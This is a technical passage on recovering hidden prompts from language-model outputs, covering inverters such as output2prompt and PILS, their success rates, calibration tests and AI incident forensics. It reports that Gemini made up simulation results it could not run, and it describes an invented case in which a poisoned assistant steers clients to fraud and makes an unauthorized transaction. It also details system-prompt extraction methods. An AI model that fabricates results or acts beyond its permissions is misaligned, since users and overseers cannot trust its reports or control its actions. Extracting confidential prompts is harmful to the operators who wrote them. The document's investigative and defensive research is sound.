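*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) trained an inverter, output2prompt, on system prompts of around 200 tokens. It was tested on four sets of hidden prompts with average lengths of 108, 192, 277 and 433 tokens, and its reconstructions averaged 173, 182, 191 and 204 tokens respectively. The inverter shortened the long prompts and padded the short ones, so the length of its reconstructions came mostly from its training prompts and very little from the outputs it was given.

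*PTP* begins with a prior that contains no human prompts. The target model generates up to 256 tokens from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The inverter learns to predict these texts backwards. It then trains on 400 real user prompts, with the target model's replies, to learn what prompts look like. An inverter trained on the 400 prompts alone learned very little.

### Language models as posterior estimators

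The usual NPE network estimates a fixed list of continuous numbers. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, and its length is unknown. Language models already handle such sequences, so an inverter can be an ordinary language model that reads the output first and then writes the prompt. Its probability for a prompt of n tokens is

log q(x|y) = Σ log q(xₜ | y, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where t runs from 1 to n + 1, and the last token is a marker that ends the prompt. If the model gives the two tokens of a short prompt probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and then gives the end marker 0.9, the whole prompt has a probability of 0.18. Because of the end marker, prompts of every length compete within a single distribution.

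The standard training loss for a language model is the negative of this sum, the same quantity that NPE minimizes. A language model trained on swapped pairs is therefore a neural posterior estimator. It can also generate the prompt from the last token to the first, as PTP's model does.

Boelts and colleagues extended NPE in a similar way, to simulators that have both discrete and continuous unknowns. Write d for the discrete unknowns and c for the continuous ones. The method splits the posterior into

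p(d, c|y) = p(d|y) p(c|d, y)

One network estimates the first factor, the distribution over the discrete unknowns, by giving class probabilities for each unknown in turn, much as a language model does for tokens. Another network estimates the second factor, the distribution over the continuous unknowns given the discrete values. The discrete part comes first because the continuous part is usually simpler once the discrete values are known.

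In one test, customers passed through two queues, and the network had to infer the arrival rate, two service rates and the number of servers in each queue (between two and six). To measure accuracy, Boelts and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the network's samples from samples of the true posterior. A score of 50% means the classifier can't tell them apart. After 100,000 simulations the score was 53.6%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary NPE that treated the server counts as continuous. In a test on a model of a nerve cell, where the discrete unknowns were the types of ion channel present, the network's probabilities for those types were off by about 2 percentage points on average.

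These results are encouraging for the principle, but the problems are far smaller than inferring a prompt. The two queues have 25 possible combinations of servers, so 100,000 simulations cover each combination about 4,000 times. A training set can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so an inverter has to generalize from those. The mixed method also requires a fixed number of unknowns, so handling text of unknown length would require a maximum length and extra variables to mark unused positions.

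The factorization could still be useful in an investigation where some of the settings are unknown as well as the prompt. An inverter could first infer the prompt, and a second network could then infer the sampling temperature from the prompt and the reply.

### What the inverters recover

The inverters that several groups have trained for language models differ mainly in what they use as y. The following table gives the percentage of prompts that each of four inverters recovered exactly from the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. "Familiar" prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts but were not used in training. The last two columns are for collections left out of training, one of requests for computer code and one of questions that people wrote to test whether a chatbot is helpful and harmless.

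| Inverter | What it sees | Training prompts | Familiar | Code | Helpful/harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All probabilities for one token | 2.33 million | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| output2prompt | Text of 64 replies | 30,000 | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS | Probabilities for 64 tokens | About 2 million | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Inv²A | Text of one reply | 15,000 from each of 8 datasets | 10.4 | not reported | not reported |

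Recovery rates were higher for the version of Llama 2 without chat training. The inverter of Morris and colleagues reached 27%, output2prompt reached 41%, and PILS, which used 32 tokens in that test, reached 51%. Models without chat training tend to repeat their prompts, which makes the prompts easier to recover.

The 2023 inverter, which started the field, is a version of T5, a small Google language model with 222 million parameters. It takes the target model's 32,000 next-token probabilities as input, arranged as a sequence of 42 blocks. It reconstructed a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* appeared as one about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The reconstruction keeps the structure of the question but gets every name wrong, and it looks convincing enough that it could easily mislead an investigator.

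Output2prompt replaced the probabilities with the text of many replies, which anyone with access to a chatbot can collect. Zhang and colleagues sampled the replies at a high temperature so that they would differ. Lowering the temperature to 1 reduced the overlap between recovered and original prompts from 57 to 45 on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases. More replies helped up to about 64, but going from 64 to 256 raised BLEU by less than one point. The extra replies must contain some further evidence about the prompt, so the limit is probably the inverter, which was trained on sets of 64.

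PILS combines the two ideas by using the probabilities for many successive tokens. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, made this affordable with some simple algebra. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden state h by a fixed matrix, so the log-probability of token i is wᵢ·h − log Z, where wᵢ is that token's row in the matrix and Z is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the log-probability of another token j removes Z:

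log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h

Each difference is one linear equation in h. For this Llama model, h has 4,096 entries, so about 4,100 probabilities contain the same information as all 32,000. (Nazir and colleagues use another hundred in case some of the equations are redundant.)

The additional tokens help because parts of the prompt show up only later in the reply. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" in the prompt only after the target model had written "fear". With the probabilities for only one token, PILS recovered 24.3% of familiar prompts, about the same as the 2023 inverter.

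*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes Inv²A, an inverter that uses the target model itself to write the prompt. A trained encoder turns the reply into a sequence of vectors, and the target model, whose weights stay fixed, produces the prompt from them. Training first brings the vectors for different replies to the same prompt closer together, then teaches the encoder to produce vectors from which the target model can write the right prompt.

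Inv²A's 10.4% is low compared with the other results in the table, but its test was harder because it provided the text of only one reply. Output2prompt recovered 4.0% in the same test. Inv²A also needed 20% to 30% as much training data to match output2prompt. However, it requires the target model's weights, and an investigator who has those can calculate likelihoods directly.

PTP, from July 2026, is the newest of these inverters and also works from the text of one reply. Its "exact match" score on a small Qwen model is 64.8, against 25.4 for output2prompt. The 64.8 can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, so it isn't comparable with the percentages in the table. Each fully recovered prompt would score 100 on token overlap (token F1), which would make PTP's average overlap at least 64.8, but it is 63.6. On similarity of meaning, output2prompt did slightly better than PTP.

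### Unfamiliar prompts and other models

The rates for familiar prompts apply to an investigator who has the right prior. Most inverters do much worse without it. The 2023 inverter's rate fell by about two-thirds on both unfamiliar collections, and output2prompt recovered almost none of the prompts in two others, one of which consisted of real conversations shared online.

The code prompts are an exception, and they produced the best-known result in this area, the increase from 17% with output2prompt to 60% with PILS. PILS did better on these unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, probably because chatbots often begin a coding answer by restating the request. For example, when asked for a Python script to average the numbers in an array, Llama 2 began its answer with a nearly identical description of the script. PILS recovered only 13% of the helpful/harmless questions, where chatbots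 presumably restate the request less often. Those questions are the better guide to incidents, which involve harmful requests more often than routine programming.

An inverter is also much less accurate on a target model it wasn't trained on. Without retraining, output2prompt's rate fell from 21% on Llama 2 to 9% on GPT-3.5, 7% on Mistral 7B and 6% on Gemma 2B. When the hidden prompt was "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?", it reconstructed Gemma's prompt as a multiple-choice question with the options Poseidon, Otsunami, Ichi and sea serpent.

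Inverters that read probabilities are even more specialized to one model. When Nazir and colleagues moved PILS from the 7B Llama 2 to the 13B version, its token F1 fell from 84 to 47. On Mistral it fell to 38, compared with 61 for output2prompt. They suggest that PILS learns to use details specific to one model's probabilities, while an inverter that reads text has to rely on more general features. In Bayesian terms, an inverter's weights encode one model's likelihood, which is wrong for any other model.

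Inv²A's rate fell from 10.4% to 6.8% on the 13B Llama 2 and to 0.9% on Qwen2-7B. When both the target model and the helpful/harmless questions were unfamiliar, its rates were between 0.8% and 6.3%. Showing GPT-4o four examples and asking it to guess the prompt worked about as well in that test and required no training.

System prompts are even harder to infer, and they matter most when an incident stems from a company's instructions. Working from eight replies, Ye and colleagues recovered 0.4% of system prompts exactly, and the other methods they tested recovered none. One reason is length, and another is that part of a system prompt may not have affected the replies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that acts as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then acts as a futurist. Unless someone types that word, the replies contain almost no evidence of the second instruction,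 so any inverter has to rely on its prior.

### What a single best guess leaves out

All the exact-match rates above come from one guess per output, usually made by greedy decoding. They measure whether an inverter can recover a prompt, but not how well it has learned the posterior over prompts that it was trained to approximate.

Suppose two inverters make the same best guesses, 40% of which are right, but one gives them an average probability of 40% and the other 99%. Both have an exact-match rate of 40%, and BLEU and similarity of meaning can't distinguish them either. An investigator could use the first inverter's probabilities to judge how much to trust its guesses, but the second's would lead the investigator to blame the wrong prompt with near certainty in most cases.

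A low exact-match rate also doesn't prove that an inverter is bad. When two equally common prompts have the same answer, like the two racing questions answered by "Sebastian Vettel", an inverter should give each a probability of 50%, but exact match scores only its best guess and gives no credit for getting those probabilities right.

The missing probabilities are easy to obtain, since an inverter can compute q(x|y) for any candidate prompt in a single pass. Nazir and colleagues plot the probabilities that PILS gives to individual prompt tokens to show when each word becomes recoverable, but they don't check whether tokens given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time.

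PTP samples several prompts for one reply. For a reply about finding out competitors' prices, it produced seven questions on roughly that subject, one of which matched the original word for word. But it got them by varying the temperature and the cutoffs for improbable tokens. These settings sharpen or flatten the distribution, so how often a prompt appears doesn't estimate its posterior probability. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cutoffs would give draws from q(x|y) itself.

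An investigator with access to the target model's probabilities can then correct those draws by giving each one a weight of p(y|x) p(x) / q(x|y). The weighted draws estimate the true posterior, as they do when a language model generates the candidates in ABC. This removes errors in the inverter's probabilities as long as the inverter generates the true prompt often enough for it to appear among the draws. It may be the best use of an inverter, because the final probabilities then depend on the target model and an explicit prior, and the inverter only supplies candidates. No inverter discussed here has been tested this way on hidden prompts.

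### Filling in a masked prompt

An inverter is normally a separate model from its target, but a diffusion language model could in principle serve as both. It fills in masked tokens over several passes, using the words on both sides. Masking the reply makes the model answer the prompt, so masking the prompt instead should make it propose a prompt for the reply.

Publicly released diffusion models are bad at filling in masked prompts. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, gave two of them, LLaDA and Dream, 128 masked tokens to fill in before some school math problems. LLaDA filled most of the space with end-of-text markers. Dream's additions reduced its accuracy on the problems from 79% to 54%.

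The cause is the last stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Developers normally mask only the replies at this stage, so the model isn't trained to reconstruct prompts. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi instead masked tokens in both the prompt and the reply. For each training example, they chose a random proportion between 0 and 1, masked that share of the combined tokens, and trained the model to restore them.

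They then gave the model a few graded texts and had it fill in partly masked grading instructions, keeping the instructions that worked best on those examples. On one benchmark, the rank correlation between the resulting grades and human ones was 0.08 for the public LLaDA model, 0.41 after further training with only replies masked, and 0.55 after training with both prompts and replies masked. On another benchmark, masking the prompts as well made little difference.

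The aim was to write useful instructions, and there was no hidden prompt to recover. The results show that instructions can be useful even when nobody would have written them. In one case, the original instructions described a score of 1 as "Very poor overall" and a score of 5 as "Excellent overall". The model replaced the five descriptions with the numbers 1.0, 1.2, 1.8, 4.8 and 5.0. This improved agreement with human graders, apparently because it encouraged scores with decimals.

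To infer prompts for a particular chatbot, a diffusion model would need training on pairs of prompts and replies from that chatbot. It would also need to be given the number of tokens to fill in, or learn to leave some of the space empty. It can only calculate a bound on log q(x|y), so the weights described above would no longer be exact. Its advantage is that an investigator can keep the known parts of a prompt, such as a published system prompt, and mask only the user's message.

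### When the training pays for itself

An inverter processes each new case in seconds, but preparing it can take a lot of compute. Li and Klabjan's reverse prompt engineering method, which asks a language model for candidate prompts and refines them, needs less preparation but takes longer on each case.

| Method | Before the first case | For each case |
|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | 1.9 million replies, 4 hours of training on one GPU | 64 replies |
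| PILS | Over 500 GB of stored probabilities, a week on four GPUs | Probabilities for up to 64 tokens |
| Inv²A | 3 hours on eight GPUs | 1 reply |
| PTP | 38 million generated tokens (an hour on one GPU) per round of training | 1 reply |
| Reverse prompt engineering | Nothing | 5 replies and 230 queries |

Training a model takes less total time, or fewer total queries, than searching separately for each case once there are more than C / (s − a) cases, where C is the time or number of queries needed for training, s is the amount needed for each separate search and a is the amount the trained model needs for each case. In the queueing problem, the simulations and training took about 500 seconds. Each new case then took 0.09 seconds, while methods that start again each time took 3.4 to 90 seconds, so NPE took less total time after 6 to 150 cases. Output2prompt would use fewer total queries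 than reverse prompt engineering after about 11,600 prompts.

A company that wants to screen thousands of flagged conversations could easily reach that number. Someone investigating a single incident won't, and would do better to concentrate the runs on prompts that might explain that output. For NPE, Boelts and colleagues similarly recommend a multi-round version that directs later simulations toward one observation.

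The calculation also assumes that the inverter stays valid. If only the mix of prompts changes, correcting for the new prior or training the inverter a little further may be enough. Further training on a few dozen examples from a new collection of prompts raised output2prompt's BLEU score from 4 to 30 on creative instructions written by another language model, but only from 3 to 8 on conversations that people had shared.

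A new version of the target model is a bigger problem because it changes the likelihood. A new system prompt also changes the likelihood if the inverter is meant to recover user messages. The update behind Grok's hateful posts was live for 16 hours, so an outsider would have had to collect 33 replies a second for that entire time to train output2prompt on that version.

An inverter also returns a prompt for text that the target model never wrote. Its training pairs are all genuine, so it cannot flag a screenshot as fake. A developer could add forged outputs labeled "no prompt" to the training data, but the inverter's output would then depend on how common those forgeries were and how closely they resembled real ones.

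## Whether the inferred probabilities can be trusted as prompts grow longer

An inverter or an ABC run can produce a list of possible causes with a probability for each. These probabilities are calibrated if causes assigned a probability of 70% are the real ones about 70% of the time. Calibration is harder with longer prompts.

### Four sources of error

In the example of the chatbot that sent a threat, jailbreaks had a posterior probability of 53%, but that figure may be too high or too low.

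| Source of error | Example | Stated probability of a jailbreak | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | The investigator assumes that 1% of prompts are jailbreaks, but the real share is 0.1% | 53% | 10% |
| Wrong simulator | The company has patched the chatbot since the incident, so jailbreaks now work 6% of the time instead of 60% | 10% | 53% |
| Poor approximation | The tolerance is so loose that insults count as threats | 18% | 53% |
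| Incomplete search | The simulated prompts include no role-play | 87% | 53% |

Simulations can expose a poor approximation or an incomplete search. The investigator simulates incidents from known prompts, including kinds that the search might miss, then hides those prompts from the method and checks how well it infers them. These tests can't expose a wrong prior or simulator, because the same prior and simulator are used to create the incidents.

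### Testing a method on invented incidents

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a standard test. The test uses the fact that, by Bayes' rule, the posterior averaged over all the outputs a model produces equals the prior. In the example, the probability of a jailbreak is 53% after a threat and 0.4% after any other reply. Threats make up 1.1% of replies, so the average is 1%, the share of jailbreaks in the prior. If a method's probabilities don't average to the prior, the computation contains a mistake.

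One invented incident isn't enough to test a method. Unlikely causes sometimes occur, so a correct method will sometimes give the true cause a low probability. A method whose posteriors are too wide may also seem to succeed, because it never rules anything out.

For an unknown that is a number, such as the sampling temperature, simulation-based calibration works like this:

1. Draw a temperature from the prior and run the model at that temperature.
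2. Show the method the output and have it draw 99 temperatures from its posterior.
3. Count how many of the 99 are lower than the true temperature.
4. Repeat this for many outputs and plot a histogram of the counts.

If the method is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow, since the true value falls outside the range of the draws too often. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased toward high or low values.

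Ranking doesn't work for a yes-or-no property of the prompt. For discrete unknowns, Boelts and colleagues compare stated probabilities with actual frequencies instead. Suppose an AI agent has leaked a password, and the investigator wants to know whether its prompt contained an injected instruction, meaning an order that an outsider hid in a web page or document for the agent to read. The test then has these steps:

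1. Draw a prompt from the prior and record whether it contains an injected instruction.
2. Run the agent on it, and keep the case only if the agent leaks a password.
3. Show the method the output without the prompt, and record the probability it gives to an injection.
4. Repeat this many times, group the cases by stated probability, and work out what share of each group really had an injection.

Suppose the investigator collects 1,000 simulated incidents, and the method's answer is always 10%, 50% or 90%.

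| Stated probability of an injection | Incidents | Incidents with an injection | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 400 | 280 | 70% |

The method assigned a 90% probability to an injection in 400 incidents, but only 70% of them involved one. Chance can't explain the gap, because the standard error for a calibrated method would be 1.5 percentage points. Ten incidents would have been too few to show miscalibration, since seven or fewer would involve an injection about 7% of the time even if the method were calibrated.

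The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of incidents. In this example it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 20, or 12 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated method would score about 1.5 points by chance, so Boelts and colleagues compute such a baseline.

The investigator can correct the method by reading its 90% as 70% and its 10% as 20%. But a well-calibrated method isn't necessarily useful. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, point out that a posterior identical to the prior passes this kind of test. A method that gave every incident a probability of 46%, the overall share of injections in the table, would be perfectly calibrated. They therefore recommend also measuring the information gain, which is the average of log p(x|y) − log p(x). The method in the table gains only 0.03 nats per incident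 over always giving 46%, and 0.11 after the correction.

The equivalent for whole prompts is a coverage test. For each simulated incident, the investigator takes the smallest set of prompts that together hold 90% of the posterior probability, then checks whether these sets contain the true prompt about 90% of the time. Nobody can list such a set for free text, but the investigator can instead draw 99 prompts from the inverter for each output and compute q(x|y) for each draw and for the true prompt. If more than about 90 of the draws are more probable than the true prompt, the true prompt lies outside the set. With an overconfident inverter, this happens in far more than 10% of incidents. No published inverter appears to come with such a test.

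### Overconfidence in much smaller problems

Hermans and colleagues ran coverage tests of NPE, ABC and several related methods on seven simulators, including models of an epidemic, a queue and colliding black holes. They used 1,024 to 131,072 simulations and checked each amortized method on at least 5,000 new cases. The other methods start from scratch for every observation, so the researchers repeated the whole analysis for 300 observations.

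Every method was overconfident on at least one simulator. The problem was worst with few simulations, but running many didn't guarantee good coverage. ABC failed even though it compared the full data rather than a summary, because any tolerance above zero accepts simulations that only resemble the observation. Methods that use early results to decide where to simulate next may carry an additional risk. If an early round wrongly gives a cause a low probability, later rounds rarely simulate it and so reinforce the mistake.

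These problems had at most three unknowns, and Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse results with more unknowns. A 20-token prompt has 20, each with tens of thousands of possible values.

Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently improved coverage, though not always by enough. An investigator could do the same with five inverters. Delaunoy (2024) developed two other remedies in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*. One, called balancing, changes training to favor cautious posteriors. The other uses Bayesian neural networks, which account for uncertainty about their weights and can work with few simulations. Both reduced overconfidence. Delaunoy argues that it is better to err on the side of caution. This also applies to investigating incidents, because a posterior that is too narrow may rule out the right explanation, while one that is too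 wide keeps a wrong explanation on the list.

Amortized methods also take much less computation to test. On the benchmarks that all methods shared, testing took around 200 days of processor time for an amortized method, compared with 2,800 for one that starts again for each observation. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend amortized methods for sensitive applications. This is a reason to train an inverter even when there are too few incidents for it to save computation overall.

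### When the prior or the simulator is wrong

If an investigator overestimated the share of jailbreaks tenfold, the inferred probabilities would still pass a calibration test, because the simulated incidents used in the test would also contain ten times too many jailbreaks. They would also pass if the investigator ran the simulations on the patched chatbot instead of the original version. Talts and colleagues state that their test checks only the computation, and Hermans and colleagues assumed a correct simulator throughout.

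Talts and colleagues recommend an additional check of the model's assumptions. The investigator draws prompts from the posterior, runs the target model on them and compares the results with the real output, preferably on features that the inference didn't use. If the real threat was 300 words long and the patched chatbot never writes more than 50, something is wrong with the simulator. The check is unlikely to reveal that jailbreaks are rarer than the investigator thought, since the simulated threats would look realistic either way. So it helps to report the likelihoods separately. A jailbreak is 12 times as likely as role-play to produce a threat, and anyone with better information about the traffic can combine that figure with their own prior.

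Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that when a model is misspecified, meaning it doesn't match reality, the exact Bayesian posterior concentrates on a "pseudo-true" value as data accumulate. This is the value whose simulated data have the smallest KL divergence from the real data. For a hidden system prompt, it is the prompt that makes the investigator's version of the model behave most like the real chatbot. Collecting more replies will make the investigator more confident in that prompt, even if it isn't the true one.

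Neural networks can fail less predictably than MCMC. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, notes that a converged MCMC chain returns the correct posterior for the assumed model, even if that model is wrong. A network may instead return probabilities that don't follow from Bayes' rule under any reading of the model. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) traces part of the error to extrapolation. The network has to handle an observation unlike anything the simulator can produce, so further training on the same simulator won't fix this part of the error.

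*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) reports experiments in which NPE and MCMC gave essentially the same posteriors when the simulator was right and considerably different ones when it was wrong. An investigator who can compute likelihoods could therefore treat disagreement between an inverter and MCMC as a warning that the simulator may be wrong, although a poorly trained inverter or a stuck chain could also make them disagree.

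One remedy is to train on a wider range of simulators, such as several versions of the chatbot at several temperatures. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) treats this range as part of the method, because the network's estimates are valid only within it. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, instead learn the gap between simulation and reality from several real observations whose causes are unknown. Outsiders often have data like this, because people post chatbot replies without the prompts. A simple method may also help, since Wang and Nott note that basic ABC often does quite well compared with more sophisticated versions when the model is wrong. Nobody appears to have tried these remedies on prompts.

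### Reweighting an inverter's guesses

When the likelihood is available, an investigator can correct an inverter's draws with the weights described earlier, a method known as importance reweighting. The weight of each draw is

w = p(x) p(y|x) / q(x|y)

Suppose an inverter gives prompt A a probability of 0.9 and prompt B a probability of 0.1, and the investigator draws 1,000 prompts.

| Prompt | Draws | Prior × likelihood | Weight of each draw | Total weight | Posterior |
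|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 25% |
| B | 100 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 60 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 75% |

The inverter favored A by 9 to 1, but B is three times as probable as A. The correction has a price, because most of the result now depends on the 100 draws of B. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when a single draw has nearly all the weight. In this example it is 176, so the 1,000 weighted draws are about as informative as 176 draws from the true posterior.

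A small effective sample size is a clear sign of a problem, but a large one doesn't prove that the search found every probable prompt. Suppose there is also a prompt C whose prior times likelihood is 92 × 10⁻¹², but the inverter has only a one-in-a-million chance of proposing it on each draw. C is then the most probable cause, at 92%. But 1,000 draws would miss it 99.9% of the time, and when they did, the effective sample size would still be about 176. MCMC can hide the same problem. For example, the single chain that Zhou and Ou ran on Li Bai's poem never left the wrong line.

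Reweighting quickly becomes impractical as prompts grow longer. Suppose the inverter's errors are independent from token to token, and each adds a random amount to log w with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. If the total is roughly normal, a prompt of n tokens gives an effective sample size of about e^(−0.09n) times the number of draws. This is 41% of the draws for 10 tokens and 0.01% for 100. For 1,000 tokens, the investigator would need about 10³⁹ draws to get an effective sample size of one.

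Reweighting is better suited to short questions like those in BayesPrompt. Nando Tezoh and colleagues' chains accepted only about 2% of edits. They could have used reweighting to check the chains, because they had a reverse model to compute q and a forward model to compute the prior and the likelihood.

### Longer prompts and simpler questions

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ possible prompts of length n. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens and 10⁴⁷⁰¹ of 1,000 tokens. Tripling the vocabulary to 150,000 tokens has about the same effect as making the prompt 10% longer, so length is the main problem.

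Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even a search limited to ordinary English leaves too many candidates to identify the exact prompt from a short reply. At 3 nats per token, an unknown 1,000-token prompt carries about 3,000 nats of uncertainty. A 40-token reply can provide at most about 120 nats of information at the same rate, which leaves at least 2,880 on average. A calibrated method would therefore have to give almost any exact wording a probability close to zero. A method that assigned 90% probability to a single 1,000-token prompt after one short reply would almost certainly be overconfident, unless the investigator already knew most of the text.

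Similar prompts can have very different effects. In an epidemic model, an infection rate of 0.31 produces much the same results as 0.30, so each simulation is informative about nearby values. In a prompt, deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report two recovered questions about who "the most professional racing driver" is. The model answered Sebastian Vettel when the question ended with "in the current century" and Denny Hulme when it ended with "in the world". In one of Zhou and Ou's tasks, the model had to pick out the words beginning with a given letter from a sentence. When their sampler changed "input sentence" to "selected SMS" in the instruction and made some other small edits, accuracy fell from 33% to 14%.

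This makes it harder for ABC-SMC to improve a prompt by small changes, and for an inverter to generalize from its training prompts. It also limits what a calibration test can show, because the test averages over many prompts and a method can pass it while being badly wrong about a few unusual wordings.

It is much easier to infer which of a few types of cause was responsible. The likelihood of a type c is an average over its possible wordings:

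p(y|c) = Σ p(x|c) p(y|x)

The investigator can estimate it by drawing prompts of that type and counting how often the behavior occurs. The number of runs depends on how rare the behavior is, and not on how long the prompts are. Measuring a rate of 5% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 1,900 runs, whether the prompts have 10 tokens or 10,000. (Longer prompts do make each run more expensive.)

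The wording still affects the inferred probabilities through p(x|c), the mix of prompts within each type. If the investigator's jailbreaks come from an old public list and the company has blocked most of them, they will succeed less often than the ones people actually send. The investigator would then underestimate the probability that a jailbreak was the cause.

If a company has logged the candidate prompts and the exact reply, one pass per candidate is enough, however long the prompts are. But the resulting probabilities sum to one even if the true prompt is missing from the log. Suppose the best candidate gives a 40-token reply a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and all the others give it 10⁻⁵⁰ or less. The best candidate's posterior probability will be nearly 100%. Yet at an average surprisal of one nat per token, a 40-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷ under the prompt that produced it,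 so none of the candidates is likely to be the true prompt. The investigator should check how well the best candidate fits as well as how far it is ahead of the others.

### Asking a language model for the probabilities

An investigator could also describe the incident to a language model and ask how probable each cause is. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, from October 2026, tested whether language models can state correct posteriors. Besides Twenty Questions, it used ProteinWorld, a set of invented worlds in which a model has to identify a protein from experimental results. The researchers gave the models the prior and the exact rules linking proteins to results, so they could compare the models' answers with the correct posterior. They ran 40 trials, one for each of eight proteins in each of five worlds.

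When the five open models in the test had to answer without reasoning first, the probability they gave to the right answer ended up more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian agent in both tasks. In one example, Google's Gemma 4 gave the most likely protein a probability of 64% when the correct figure was 97%. It gave 97% when it could reason first.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior, so simulation is the natural way to estimate it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this approach but could not run code at first. The table shows its answers for one example as percentages.

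| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with instructions not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10 | 55 | 37 | 36 |
| Glycorectin | 1 | 45 | 21 | 22 |
| Luminase | 4 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Somatoplexin | 85 | 0 | 27 | 26 |

When Gemini could only reason, it made up the results of a simulation it couldn't have run. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that together had a probability of 42%. Later evidence can't correct that kind of mistake, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. Gemma 4 didn't invent a simulation in the same situation, and models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, may not either.

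The researchers also asked models about related future events and looked for contradictions, such as probabilities that add up to more than 100%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions together, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. An investigator should therefore ask about all the possible causes in the same conversation.

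None of these tests involved inferring a prompt. In ProteinWorld, the models had the probability that each protein would produce each result. A language model has no such figures for how often a particular chatbot makes threats after a jailbreak or a role-play request, but it could collect them if the investigator let it run the simulations on the chatbot.

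## Incident investigation: records and replay, or inference

If a record of the prompt exists, investigators don't need to infer it. A good log also contains information that no posterior can provide, such as who sent a message and when. An investigation should therefore start with the records and use inference only where they are missing, incomplete or in dispute.

### Who can see which records

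*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. It illustrates this with an invented incident that three parties investigate. A financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients toward a fraudulent product over several weeks and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction.

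| Access | Investigator | What they can examine | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The company that supplied the model | Weights, training data and training settings | Poisoned training examples caused the steering (high confidence) |
| Grey-box | The financial firm | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls | A suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behavior on its own (medium confidence) |
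| Black-box | A regulator | Inputs and outputs | The harmful behavior is systematic, but its source is unclear (low confidence) |

The cause in this story lies in the training data. An investigator who considered only prompts would still have found one that fit better than the rest, and might have blamed it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes includes poisoned training data, a substituted model, and a model with nothing wrong with it producing a harmful output without any attack. The candidates compared using Bayes' rule need to include these too.

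### How quickly the prompt disappears

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the evidence that vanishes fastest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from the most to the least fleeting:

1. The memory of the chips that run the model, including its activations
2. The full prompt, as the software assembled it for the model
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
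4. The working memory of the host computer
5. Logs of requests and replies
6. The collection of documents that the system searches
7. Saved records of an agent's actions, and its long-term memory
8. The model's weights
9. The training data and its history

The prompt is in the second group of evidence to disappear, and it is usually lost with the request unless the software logs it. The hidden states that SipIt needs to recover a prompt exactly are in the first group, so they are even less likely to survive. The model's developer usually holds the longest-lasting evidence, and the people affected by the incident can't get it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their scheme as a first scaffold, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

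In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the traces left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and can send email, control a browser and execute commands. They installed it on a virtual computer, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

OpenClaw's session transcripts contain the user's messages, the model's replies, every tool call with its result, and as much of the model's reasoning as its provider reveals. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so its contents survive. The runtime logs can show what tools the model had available, but OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours.

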